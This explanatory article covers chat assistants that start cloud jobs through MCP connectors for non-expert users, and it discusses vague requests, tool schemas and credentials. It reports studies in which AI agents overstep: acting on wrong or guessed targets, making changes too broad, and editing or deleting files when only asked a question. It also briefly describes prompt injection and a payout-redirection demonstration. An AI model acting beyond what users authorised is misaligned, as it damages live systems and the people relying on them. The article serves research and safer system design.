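# Language models that start cloud jobs for non-expert users: permissions, runaway costs and changes to live systems

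## How a chat message starts a cloud job

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software from a provider over the internet. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Until recently, starting a job on one of them took someone who knew how to use the provider's web control panel (the console), type a command or write a program. Now someone can type a request in ordinary words to a language model, the kind of software behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model turns the request into a structured instruction, and other software carries it out in their company's cloud account.

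Many of the people who type such requests are non-expert users, meaning they are allowed to ask for a result but cannot readily judge the command that produces it, its cost or its side effects. They may be experts in other work, such as sales or accounting. To them, starting a job looks like asking a question, but the job can cost far more than they expect and can change systems that customers depend on.

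### Functions, pipelines and pay-per-use billing

A serverless function is a piece of code that a cloud provider runs on demand and bills by use. The provider manages the servers, so the customer doesn't have to. A developer uploads the code once and chooses what triggers it, such as a visit to a web page, the arrival of a file, a time of day, or a request from a language model. When the trigger fires, the provider finds a machine, runs the code and then frees the machine. AWS sells this service as Lambda, Microsoft as Azure Functions and Google as Cloud Run functions. Researchers call it Function-as-a-Service, or FaaS.

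The customer typically pays for each call and for the time and memory it uses, and pays nothing while the function sits idle. The provider automatically runs one copy of the function for a single request and many copies side by side if a thousand requests arrive together, up to whatever limit applies to the account. This suits an online shop on a busy day, but it also removes a crude check on oversized requests. A company with one server of its own notices such a request because the server slows down, whereas a serverless platform completes the work and the company is charged for it.

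A data pipeline is a chain of jobs that reads, transforms and writes data, often from a single trigger. A typical pipeline might collect yesterday's orders, convert the currencies, total them by region and write a table that a dashboard displays. Engineers draw the chain as boxes and arrows, with no arrow leading back to an earlier box. This shape is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, an abbreviation that appears in the names of many pipeline tools. Companies often store the results in partitions, which are slices of a dataset that might each hold one day of data. Rerunning a pipeline over past dates is called a backfill.

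### From the sentence to the job

Suppose a company gives its staff a chat assistant and connects it to the sales data through two tools. `run_backfill(dataset, start, end, environment)` recomputes a dataset between two dates, in either a test copy or the live system. `delete_partition(dataset, date)` removes one day of data. An engineer would know that both are needed because a clean re-run sometimes requires deleting the old day's data first. In early December 2026, a sales manager types "refresh last month's figures".

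The sentence goes to the host, which is the software around the model that holds the conversation, runs the tool calls and can refuse them. The host passes the sentence to the model together with a definition of each tool on offer. Here is a definition of `run_backfill` in the format that AWS prescribes for making a Lambda function available to a model:

```json
{
  "name": "run_backfill",
  "description": "Recompute a dataset for a range of past dates.",
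  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "dataset": { "type": "string", "description": "e.g. sales_daily" },
      "start": { "type": "string", "description": "first date, YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "end": { "type": "string", "description": "last date, YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "environment": { "type": "string", "description": "staging or production" }
    },
    "required": ["dataset", "start", "end", "environment"]
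  }
}
```

"Staging" is the test copy and "production" is the live system. The model relies mostly on the descriptions, which are written in ordinary prose. In this format, a text field has a type and a description but no list of permitted values, so the words "staging or production" are only advice to the model. If the company wants to keep the assistant out of production, it has to block access in the function's code or in the permissions.

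The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its parameters. At this point the call is only text, and nothing happens in the cloud until other software acts on it. Leaving out some metadata, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "run_backfill",
    "arguments": {
      "dataset": "sales_daily",
      "start": "2026-11-01",
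      "end": "2026-11-30",
      "environment": "production"
    }
  },
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1
}
```

This layout comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools and passes calls on to the service behind them. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey that counted 17,845 MCP server projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. "Connector" is a plainer word for an MCP server, and it also covers the proprietary equivalents that some vendors build.

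The host can still stop the call before it reaches the connector. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on the conversation. It also says that a human should always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" is a recommendation, weaker than "must", and the specification leaves the form of the interaction to whoever builds the host. The project's architecture description makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and the protocol's security policies. So one company's assistant might show the sales manager the four values and a button, while another's shows a progress wheel, and both use the protocol unmodified.

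If the host allows the call, the connector translates it into a request to the cloud's programming interface and attaches credentials. The cloud checks whether the identity behind those credentials may perform this operation on this resource. That identity may be the manager's or a service identity, which is a software account with its own permissions. In either case, the cloud doesn't check whether the manager meant to use the production system, or whether anyone should recompute November's data while the finance department is closing the month's books.

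The function then runs. On AWS's agent gateway, it receives the four values from the call and a small standard record with the tool's name and identifiers for the message, the request, the gateway and the target. The record doesn't include the manager's name or the sentence the manager typed, so the code can't compare the values with that sentence.

The function usually starts further work. AWS's diagram of its Lambda connector shows the function connecting to other AWS services, private networks and the public internet. In the example, `run_backfill` would request thirty daily runs from the pipeline system, each made up of several jobs. Some of those jobs may start others, such as one that emails a report to the regional offices whenever new figures arrive. The assistant tells the user only that the refresh has started, not which jobs will follow.

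Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a real tool of a similar kind, `trigger_dag`, which starts a pipeline in Google's managed version of Airflow, a widely used pipeline scheduler. The tool takes two text fields, the environment and the pipeline's identifier. It returns an identifier for the run, a state such as "queued" or "running", timestamps and a pointer to the logs. It does not return a cost estimate or a count of the jobs the run will start.

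Google also attaches risk hints to the tool, which a host can use to decide when to ask for confirmation. The hints mark `trigger_dag` as not read-only, not safe to repeat, and not destructive. "Not destructive" is easy to misread, because starting a run only adds a run, but the pipeline it starts may be programmed to overwrite or delete things. A single hint cannot cover this risk, since the same tool starts both harmless and dangerous pipelines. Google notes that most client software treats such hints as untrusted, which seems wise here.

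### Connectors at the three large providers

All three providers now offer connectors through which a model can start jobs, though the routes differ.

The AWS one is the broadest. AWS (2026) made its MCP Server generally available on 6 May 2026. Through a single tool, `call_aws`, a model can execute any of more than 15,000 operations with the user's existing credentials, AWS explains in its launch post, and running a Lambda function is one of those operations. Administrators can limit the server to read-only actions while the human user keeps the right to make changes. AWS also publishes narrower open-source connectors. AWS lists one that runs Lambda functions as tools and another that executes workflows in Step Functions, its service for chaining functions together. The Lambda connector requires no change to the function's code. A function that somebody wrote years ago, for another program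 to call with carefully prepared inputs, can thus become a model's tool through configuration alone. (The agent gateway is stricter: there, a developer has to adapt an existing function to a new input format.)

Microsoft made its support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in Azure Functions generally available in January 2026, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Releases Azure Functions Support for Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026). A developer declares a function as a tool and gives it a name, a description and a set of properties. Microsoft says an agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools, first lists the available tools and then fills in the properties of the one it calls. Even the introductory example in Microsoft's *MCP tool trigger for Azure Functions* writes data, by saving a code snippet to cloud storage. Microsoft's *Azure Functions MCP Extension* (2026)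 reported in June that tool executions had grown 15-fold in six months, but it gave no absolute number and did not separate developers from other users.

Google's connectors became generally available on 1 May 2026. Google Cloud's *Supported products* includes the data warehouse BigQuery, the pipeline tool managed Airflow, the data-processing system Spark and, in preview, Google's own command line. There is also a connector for Cloud Run, which hosts Google's serverless functions. Its tools in Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* inspect services and deploy new ones, but none of them invokes an existing function. The simplest ready-made way to start a job on Google's cloud from a chat message is therefore through managed Airflow.

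Customers used to have to switch these connectors on separately. Since 17 March 2026, Google Cloud has been gradually making them available by default whenever a customer enables a supported product. A caller still needs the right permissions, but a company can now have a working connector that nobody there decided to install.

The providers wrote most of this documentation for developers, and AWS presents its server as a product for coding agents, but there is no technical restriction to those uses. AWS lists chatbot applications such as Claude Desktop among the programs that can use MCP servers, and Google Cloud's *Use the Managed Service for Apache Airflow remote MCP server* names ChatGPT and Claude. A sales manager's chat application can use the same connector that an engineer sets up for a coding assistant.

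### What used to stand in between

Before models had tools, a person had to carry out whatever the model suggested. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, says the user was the model's "hands", opening the documents, running the pipeline and sending the email one step at a time. Granados considers this wasted effort, and for someone who knew how to run a pipeline it mostly was. The sales manager did not know how, so the request had to go to someone who did. This added several checks, some of them by accident.

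A cloud console typically shows the name of the environment, the jobs already running and the resources a command will affect, and it often requires a second click before a deletion. Someone who uses it every day learns to notice the word "production" at the top of the screen. Someone who starts a job from a chat window sees none of this unless the chat application's designers chose to show it.

Starting a job from a chat message skips part of code review, in which a second engineer reads a change before it takes effect. Someone presumably reviewed `run_backfill` when it was written, but nobody reviews this particular use of it, with these dates and this environment. Previously, a large or unusual backfill might well have gone through a script that a colleague looked over.

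The most important check that the chat interface removes is probably the specialist. A data engineer who got the manager's message would have known that "figures" could mean three different tables, and perhaps that someone had already re-run the November figures on Tuesday, and would have asked the manager about it. The engineer would also have taken two days to get round to the request, and the company bought the assistant to avoid that delay. These checks can fail, since experts delete the wrong things in consoles and reviewers approve changes they have barely read, but they put a person who understood the job between the request and its execution. The chat interface can run the job without that person.

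### When the model writes the function too

The sales manager's assistant picks from functions that engineers wrote beforehand. In a more ambitious design, the model also writes the function. Wang, Schirmer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM4FaaS* by asking 26 people without programming experience to describe four automations for a fictional smart home, in Chinese and in their own words. The easiest was to switch one device on or off in response to an event, and the hardest was to switch a set of devices in response to a sensor reading. The system combined each description with a fixed prompt and the smart home's source code, sent the result to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and deployed the code it returned on a small open-source serverless platform. The model had one attempt, with no follow-up questions.

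The researchers also had GPT-4o turn the same descriptions into complete stand-alone programs, which they then built and started by hand. These ran without errors about as often as the serverless functions (88.42% against 87.58%), but only 43.48% did what the task required, compared with 71.47% of the functions. Wang and colleagues attribute the functions' higher success rate to their simpler format, which leaves the model less surrounding code to write. Success rates fell as the tasks got harder, from 86.96% on the easiest to 81.54% on the next, and were lower still on the other two.

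The gap between 87.58% and 71.47% is the most useful result here for non-expert users, because it means that roughly 16 in every 100 functions ran without an error but did the wrong thing. Software can detect a crash and try again, but Wang and colleagues point out that no automatic check exists for functions that run and do the wrong thing, so software can't just repeat the request until it works. When they submitted identical descriptions ten times, the results for the most complex task varied between attempts. In a living room, this kind of failure means that a lamp stays off, while for the sales manager it would mean a dashboard full of plausible but wrong numbers.

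Wang and colleagues did not test safety. They passed a function if it ran and did the task, and did not measure whether it also did something else, what it cost to run or what permissions it held. The participants did not operate the functions, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have noticed a failure. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would very likely score higher. It is hard to guess how much higher, because the researchers also counted a failure when a participant left out an essential detail, and they could not separate those cases from the model's own mistakes. A better model can ask for a missing detail if its designers let it, but it cannot get that detail from the request itself.

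Research on chaining functions together for developers has had similar results. *Action Engine* (Esashi, Lertpongrujikorn and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that splits a plain-language request into sub-tasks, finds library functions that match each one, works out which function's output feeds which other function's input, and compiles the result into a workflow ready to run. In tests with GPT-4o on 300 requests, every workflow was valid in form, but the choice of functions matched the reference answer much less often, with scores between 34% and 42% on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous functions.

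Those scores somewhat understate the system's performance because the library held many near-duplicate functions. For one request about a restaurant menu, the reference answer used `FindRestaurant` and `GetMenu`, so a workflow built from `TopRestaurants` and `GetRestaurantMenu` was marked wrong. Running the workflows could not settle such cases because the test functions had no code.

Real clouds offer even more tools to choose from. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues generated 16,837 for Azure alone, and the best models of October 2025 failed almost completely on the hardest of their Azure tasks, such as repairing a broken application. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that failure rate is out of date. The models in the study often carried out only part of a solution, which still matters because a sales manager, unlike an engineer, usually cannot recognise a half-finished change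 in a live account.

Esashi and colleagues describe Action Engine as an assistant for cloud developers and conclude that a developer still has to verify its workflows. The sales manager's company has nobody to do this check unless it assigns someone.

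## How a vague request becomes a specific command

Suppose a sales manager asks a model to "refresh last month's figures." The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open which action, which object or how wide a scope the manager has in mind. A colleague could leave those details open for a while and ask about them later, but `run_backfill` has four required fields, and each needs a value before the job can start. The request only hints at the dates. The model fills in the rest, and the manager may never learn that there were choices to make.

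### One sentence, 36 readings

Suppose the manager types the sentence on Thursday 3 December 2026. "Figures" could mean any of three tables: `sales_daily`, `sales_regional` or `revenue_booked`. "Last month" could mean November, the last 30 days, or the accounting month, which might have ended on Saturday 28 November if the company counts in whole weeks. The job could run in the test copy or the live system. "Refresh" could mean recomputing the numbers, or clearing out the old ones first. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. The table starts with the most obvious combination and then changes one thing at a time.

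| What the manager might mean | What the model would have to send |
|---|---|
| Recompute November's daily sales in the live system | `run_backfill("sales_daily", "2026-11-01", "2026-11-30", "production")` |
| The last 30 days | `run_backfill("sales_daily", "2026-11-03", "2026-12-02", "production")` |
| The accounting month | `run_backfill("sales_daily", "2026-11-01", "2026-11-28", "production")` |
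| Revenue as it stands in the accounts | `run_backfill("revenue_booked", "2026-11-01", "2026-11-30", "production")` |
| A trial run in the test copy | `run_backfill("sales_daily", "2026-11-01", "2026-11-30", "staging")` |
| Throw out the old numbers and start again | `delete_partition("sales_daily", "2026-11-01")`, the same for the other 29 days, then `run_backfill` as in the first row |

In a 37th reading, the manager only wants the dashboard to show the newest numbers, and no job needs to run.

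These mistakes differ widely in severity. A needless trial run wastes some computing time, whereas the command in the last row deletes thirty days of data before anything replaces them. `delete_partition` has no field for the environment, so even if the model had chosen the test copy, the deletion would happen in whichever environment the engineers had set for the connector.

When a request leaves out a value, the model tends to fill in one that fits the conversation, the tool descriptions and the patterns in its training data. Here the table name probably comes from the tool description, where an engineer wrote "e.g. sales_daily" to show what a dataset name looks like. The example now works as a default, although nobody chose it as one.

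In an example from Anthropic's documentation page *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and the model may call the weather tool with "New York, NY" and Fahrenheit. The largest Claude models, Opus, are much more likely to notice missing information and ask for it, while the mid-sized Sonnet models might ask or might infer a reasonable value. Anthropic's *Define tools* adds that the small Haiku models may infer missing parameters. A company that picks a cheap, fast model for its staff assistant may therefore get more guesses.

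Dates are a common source of ambiguity in data work. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025), on turning questions into database queries, notes that the meaning of "last year" can depend on today's date, the fiscal year or the timestamps in the data. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a question about a company's operating losses where the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A standard model answered immediately and wrongly combined the two years.

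Models also sometimes act when the user has only asked a question. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had a language model continue 100 real coding sessions in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Three mid-2026 models still created, edited or deleted files in 6 to 31 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. Some of those edits changed only comments or documentation. But if a manager asks "why are last month's figures so low?", the model may re-run the pipeline as well as answer.

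### What UnderSpecBench measured

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied and measured this kind of vagueness. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench (July 2026), has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical tasks are deleting old branches of code, rolling back a test release, silencing an alert and shortening how long a system keeps its logs. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

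Each family comes in 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ along three axes:

- **Intent clarity**, in four levels, is how plainly the user states the action.
- **Target certainty**, also in four levels, runs from a complete and unique name down to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects.
- **Blast radius**, in two levels, is how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The low level places the action somewhere contained, and the high level places it on a shared or live system.

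All 32 versions have the same files, tools and correct action, and differ only in wording, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and host: Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and in the open-source OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex and in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode. The agents acted without human confirmation. A fixed program for each task then compared the state of the system before and after the run, so an agent's own account of its actions didn't count. A run was a safe success if the agent changed the intended object and did nothing more. It was an overstep if the agent acted on a wrong target or acted more broadly or destructively than the task needed.

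The results below are pooled across the five combinations and cover only the runs in which the agent acted. Each cell lists results from the clearest wording to the vaguest, except in the last row, which goes from low potential damage to high.

| What changed in the wording | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target certainty | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
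| Intent clarity | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Leaving out the target did by far the most harm. An agent can often work out what a vague verb means if the target has a unique name, but when the target isn't named, it finds a plausible object and acts on that, even if the verb is clear. The 67.9% for named targets looks low partly because the verb was still vague in many of those runs. This is a problem for the sales manager, who knows what "refresh" means but has never heard of `sales_daily`.

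The agents still acted in 59.5% of runs when the target was vaguest, compared with 70.9% when it was clearest. Potential damage made almost no difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread.

The abstract's figure of 55.8–67.8% for runs that violated at least one boundary covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the five combinations violated at least one boundary in 27.0–46.3% and achieved safe success in 15.5–36.8%. In most of the remaining runs, the agent asked, declined, stopped at a plan or did nothing useful. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rates of both safe success and boundary violations because it acted in 83% of its runs.

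When agents held back, they almost never refused outright. How often they asked a question depended mainly on the model, ranging from 1.7% of runs for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. It also depended on the host. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped at an analysis or a plan. Questions became more common as the target got vaguer, but vaguer intent did not produce a steady rise. Ji and colleagues think this is because several matching objects give the agent something definite to ask about, while a vague intention doesn't.

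The type of system also mattered. On seven of the nine kinds of task, where the right action changes one self-contained object, agents went too far in 14.4–37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, though Ji and colleagues treat the last figure more as a trend than a precise estimate. These two kinds of task go through shared control systems, where changing one setting affects things the user never mentioned. A pipeline scheduler looks much more like a shared control system than a single file.

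The exact rates probably don't carry over to a sales manager. Two of the three models were small, and all three are now old. Ji and colleagues used real tools such as git but simulated the heavier services, including those that manage clusters of servers. The agents also had a command line, so they could make far more mistakes than an assistant with two tools. On the other hand, the prompts came from specialists, and non-experts are less likely to know the exact name of what they want changed.

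UnderSpecBench also leaves out vague dates, which are central to "last month's figures". *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) included them in a test of five models on 60 simulated office tasks. The agents always picked the right tool, but when the right object depended on a date or on recency, agents that had to act without asking chose the wrong object in 90–100% of runs, typically by moving the wrong calendar event. The test was small and used older models, so the percentages should be treated as rough.

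### Newer and stronger models

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, from GPT-4o up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 paired tasks. Each pair had one version that the agent should carry out and a near-identical one in which it should decline or ask. An agent had to get both right to score, so one that always acted or always held back would score zero. The best overall score was 59.5%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model scored above 69.4% on pairs with a missing parameter, or above 53.3% on pairs with an ambiguous action. Models held back about equally often whether the task involved changing something (63.0%) or only retrieving information (62.0%), which fits the flat blast-radius result in UnderSpecBench.

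The latest models do better than earlier ones when search results show that a request is ambiguous, but they still usually act when the results don't show it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched. When the search tool listed one reservation and mentioned that there were two, 36 earlier agents still cancelled in 54% of runs on average. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra never did; they opened the second reservation and stopped. When the tool returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, the same three models acted in 93–100% of runs.

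It is hard to blame the model for that, because nothing it could see distinguished one reservation from two. Zhao and colleagues prove that in this situation no agent can, before asking, be more careful when there are two records than when there is one. The result shows that a better model won't make up for a badly designed lookup. If the company's catalogue search returns `sales_daily` for "figures" and leaves out `revenue_booked`, even the strongest model on the market will probably recompute `sales_daily` without saying anything.

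*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how the person asking affects the result. A language model rephrased 74 web tasks in the voices of different people, including domain experts, retired people with little technical background and busy managers. Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then attempted the tasks. On average, they met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions, 50.4% with those from the simulated experts and 40.2% with those from the simulated retirees.

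All nine models did worse when the request came in someone's own words, but vagueness explains only part of the drop. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent worked on what the user had asked for and still got something wrong. In another 11%, it stopped because the user had told it to. All the users were simulated.

### Asking a question

The natural remedy is for the assistant to ask, as the data engineer would have done. Models seem to recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, which is the main finding of *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026). This habit can be changed. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex host produced more questions because it gives the model an explicit tool for asking. *LHAW* (2026) changed only the instructions, telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was busy. The model completed more of the work when told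 the user was waiting, but gained less from each question.

Asking for clarification interrupts the user. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, found that a separate clarification step raised task success but also produced more unnecessary questions. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tried a stricter rule, under which the agent could not act until it had tied every name in the request to one specific object. Actions on the wrong object fell from as much as 26% of runs to zero, but completed tasks fell from 74% to 32%, or to 26% in the strictest version. So in roughly 42 to 48 of every 100 runs, the rule delayed a task that agents acting directly had got right. Their scoring counted a question as an unfinished task, though a real user would usually answer it. But someone who has to answer that many unneeded questions will start looking for a way around the assistant.

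A general instruction to be careful has a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling agents to do only what the user's words authorised. When the search tool mentioned a second match, the earlier agents then acted 9% of the time, down from 54%. But most of them also acted much less often when there was only one match and nothing to ask about.

The agent also has to ask the right questions. In Li and colleagues' test, only 24% of the 609 questions that agents asked were about a requirement the user had left out, and forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the lost performance. The user must also be able to answer. "Do you want `sales_daily` or `revenue_booked`?" is precise, but the sales manager can't answer it. The agent could offer the same choice in terms the manager understands: "Do you mean the sales on the dashboard or the revenue in the accounts?"

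### Menus, required fields and defaults

A form can replace the conversation. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, described in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a connector can respond to a tool call by asking the host to show the user a short form. For the sales manager it might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Which figures do you want to recompute?",
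    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "dataset": {
          "type": "string",
          "title": "Figures",
          "oneOf": [
            { "const": "sales_daily", "title": "Sales, as on the dashboard" },
            { "const": "sales_regional", "title": "Sales by regional office" },
            { "const": "revenue_booked", "title": "Revenue, as in the accounts" }
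          ]
        },
        "start": { "type": "string", "format": "date", "title": "First day" },
        "end": { "type": "string", "format": "date", "title": "Last day" }
      },
      "required": ["dataset", "start", "end"]
    }
  }
}
```

The manager sees ordinary phrases, and the function receives exact names. The host has to let the user change the answers before sending them and offer a way to decline. But hosts don't have to support forms, so a company should check that its chat application does.

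When the model picks from a menu in the tool definition, it is less likely to use a misspelt or invented name, but it can still choose the wrong table, since all three are valid. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists values from outside the menu as a known problem, which can occur when the developer hasn't switched on strict checking or the menu is too long. When the manager picks from a menu, the choice also establishes which table the manager means. This takes a few clicks each time and requires an engineer to keep the list current, and the manager is stuck if the right option isn't on it.

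Developers can use fixed rules instead of the model to calculate dates. The system in *From Natural Language to PromQL* (2026), which queries monitoring data, uses such rules to turn phrases like "last N days" and the names of months into exact start and end times. *ProSPy* (2026) has the model do the conversion, but accepts only absolute dates and prompts the model to record the assumptions. Fixed rules produce the same dates for the same phrase every time, but they can't establish whether the manager means calendar months or accounting months.

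Making a field required has limited effect because a model can fill it by guessing. All four fields of `run_backfill` were required from the start, as was the location in Anthropic's weather example. It helps more to require a value that the user knows, the model can't easily invent and the server can check.

Zhao and colleagues tested a similar case in a simulated online shop by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. The shop's original lookup returned the wrong customer first. With that lookup, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. The researchers then altered the lookup so that, when two customers matched, it returned no account until the user answered one extra question by giving the right street. Changes to the wrong account fell to zero,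 and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode.

This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, though it assumes that the user is truthful and knows the street. The sales manager might similarly give the name of the dashboard where the old numbers appear, which the server could match to a table. If asked for the dataset's internal name, the manager would just ask the model to guess it.

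Safe defaults take effect when nobody answers. By default, `run_backfill` could run on the test copy instead of the live system, cover no more than 31 days, and leave old data in place. But a safe default often fails to do what the person wanted. A manager whose refresh went to the test copy will see the old numbers on the dashboard and conclude that the assistant is broken. With forms, the protocol recommends that hosts fill in default values beforehand, and people tend to press "Submit" on a form that already looks complete, so filling in "production" is probably worse than leaving the field blank.

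There is little direct evidence on defaults. The closest is in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), where deleting an explicit scope statement from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

### Reading the interpretation back

An assistant can also state how it interprets a request before it acts. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested this at Microsoft with 24 spreadsheet users. It is one of the few studies here with human participants who are not professional programmers. Their prototype asked clarifying questions, then showed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, which the user could edit before anything changed. If the user skipped a question, the prototype made an assumption and listed it in the plan instead of asking again.

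Participants made fewer corrections afterwards and liked the experience better when the assistant used a plan than when it didn't. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good. A person can look at a poor first attempt at a spreadsheet and ask for another, but a cloud job may already have run up a bill or replaced live data by then. Making corrections before the work starts therefore matters more for cloud jobs.

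People may also trust a stated interpretation too much. In the user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants judged whether an agent's finished work was correct, using a redesigned display that showed the assumptions behind it. They found the assumptions useful, but their confidence also rose, and it rose most when they accepted work that was wrong.

A read-back catches the errors that its reader can recognise. Suppose the assistant writes, "I'll recompute daily sales for 1 to 30 November in the live system and replace the numbers on the dashboard." The manager will notice at once if the dates should have been the accounting month, but may well not consider whether it is safe to replace those numbers while the finance department is closing the books.

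## Whose permissions the job runs with

Suppose the assistant has shown its form and the sales manager has picked "Revenue, as in the accounts". The call now names `revenue_booked`, a table that only the finance team may recompute. The manager doesn't know this rule, and it isn't in the tool definition. The cloud checks the credentials that the connector attaches, not who made the request, so those credentials determine whether the job runs.

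### One request, three sets of credentials

The simplest arrangement is a shared service identity. An engineer creates one account, say `assistant-pipelines`, and the connector uses it for everyone's requests. The finance team uses the same assistant, so the account has permission to recompute all three tables. When the sales manager's call arrives, the connector attaches the account's credentials. The cloud checks that `assistant-pipelines` may write to `revenue_booked` and starts the job. The cloud's log shows `assistant-pipelines` as the caller.

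*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that, in a hurry, gives its purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke company policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered bank details for suppliers. Companies choose shared accounts anyway because one account is quick to set up and keeps working at night, when nobody is signed in. An engineer can make the connector look up the manager's department before it acts, but if that check has a bug, the cloud won't catch the mistake.

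The connector can instead use the manager's own permissions, which the manager delegates by signing in. The cloud then checks whether the manager may write to `revenue_booked`, finds that they may not, and returns an error. The company doesn't have to write new rules, since its existing rules for staff apply. But the assistant can also do everything else the manager may do. If the manager may delete old sales data, the assistant can delete it too, even when the manager only asked for a refresh. Founders of small companies often have permission for everything, and by signing in they give the assistant the same permissions.

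A third possibility is a permission that covers one task and then expires. For an ordinary refresh of the sales figures, it might contain:

```
person:       sales manager, through the staff assistant
operation:    run_backfill
dataset:      sales_daily
dates:        2026-11-01 to 2026-11-30
environment:  production
calls:        1
expires:      10 minutes after issue
```

With this permission, the model can't recompute another table or run the job twice. When the manager asks for `revenue_booked`, the software that issues permissions has to check the manager's rights and refuse. If it skips that check, it will issue a ten-minute permission to recompute only the revenue table, and one call is enough to disrupt finance's month-end work. A short lifetime limits later misuse of a permission, but it doesn't ensure that the manager was entitled to it.

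### The confused deputy

Under the shared account, the assistant is a confused deputy, meaning a program with broad permissions that can be made to use them for someone who lacks them. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory. A user told the compiler to save some output to the billing file in that directory, and it overwrote the billing records, which the user could not have done directly.

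Most current research on the problem assumes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. The same result follows without an attacker when the sales manager picks the wrong item from a menu.

Popular toolkits for building assistants leave this gap open unless the developer closes it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All of them control which tools a model can call, but by default none reliably blocks a call containing values the user isn't allowed to use. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Checking the call's format doesn't help, because the attacker's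 account number is as well-formed as the merchant's, just as `revenue_booked` is as valid a table name as `sales_daily`.

Mellafe Zuvic also built a gate that refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list an operator had written beforehand. The list has to come from outside the model, because a model that can add to it can approve its own calls.

The system should allow an action only if the user and the assistant are both permitted to take it and the task needs it. In the table, the manager has asked for revenue in the second row and for a refresh of November's sales in every other row. The company has barred the assistant from deleting anything.

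| Call the model proposes | User may | Assistant may | Task needs it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute `sales_daily` for November | yes | yes | yes | runs |
| Recompute `revenue_booked` for November | no | yes | yes | refused |
| Delete November's old `sales_daily` data first | yes | no | yes | refused |
| Recompute `sales_daily` for all of 2024 | yes | yes | no | refused |

Delegated credentials keep a job within the user's own permissions. An administrator can limit the job further by restricting the connector, for example with AWS's read-only setting. It is much harder to limit each job to the permissions its task needs, because nobody has a list of them.

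### When the function may do more than anyone in the chat

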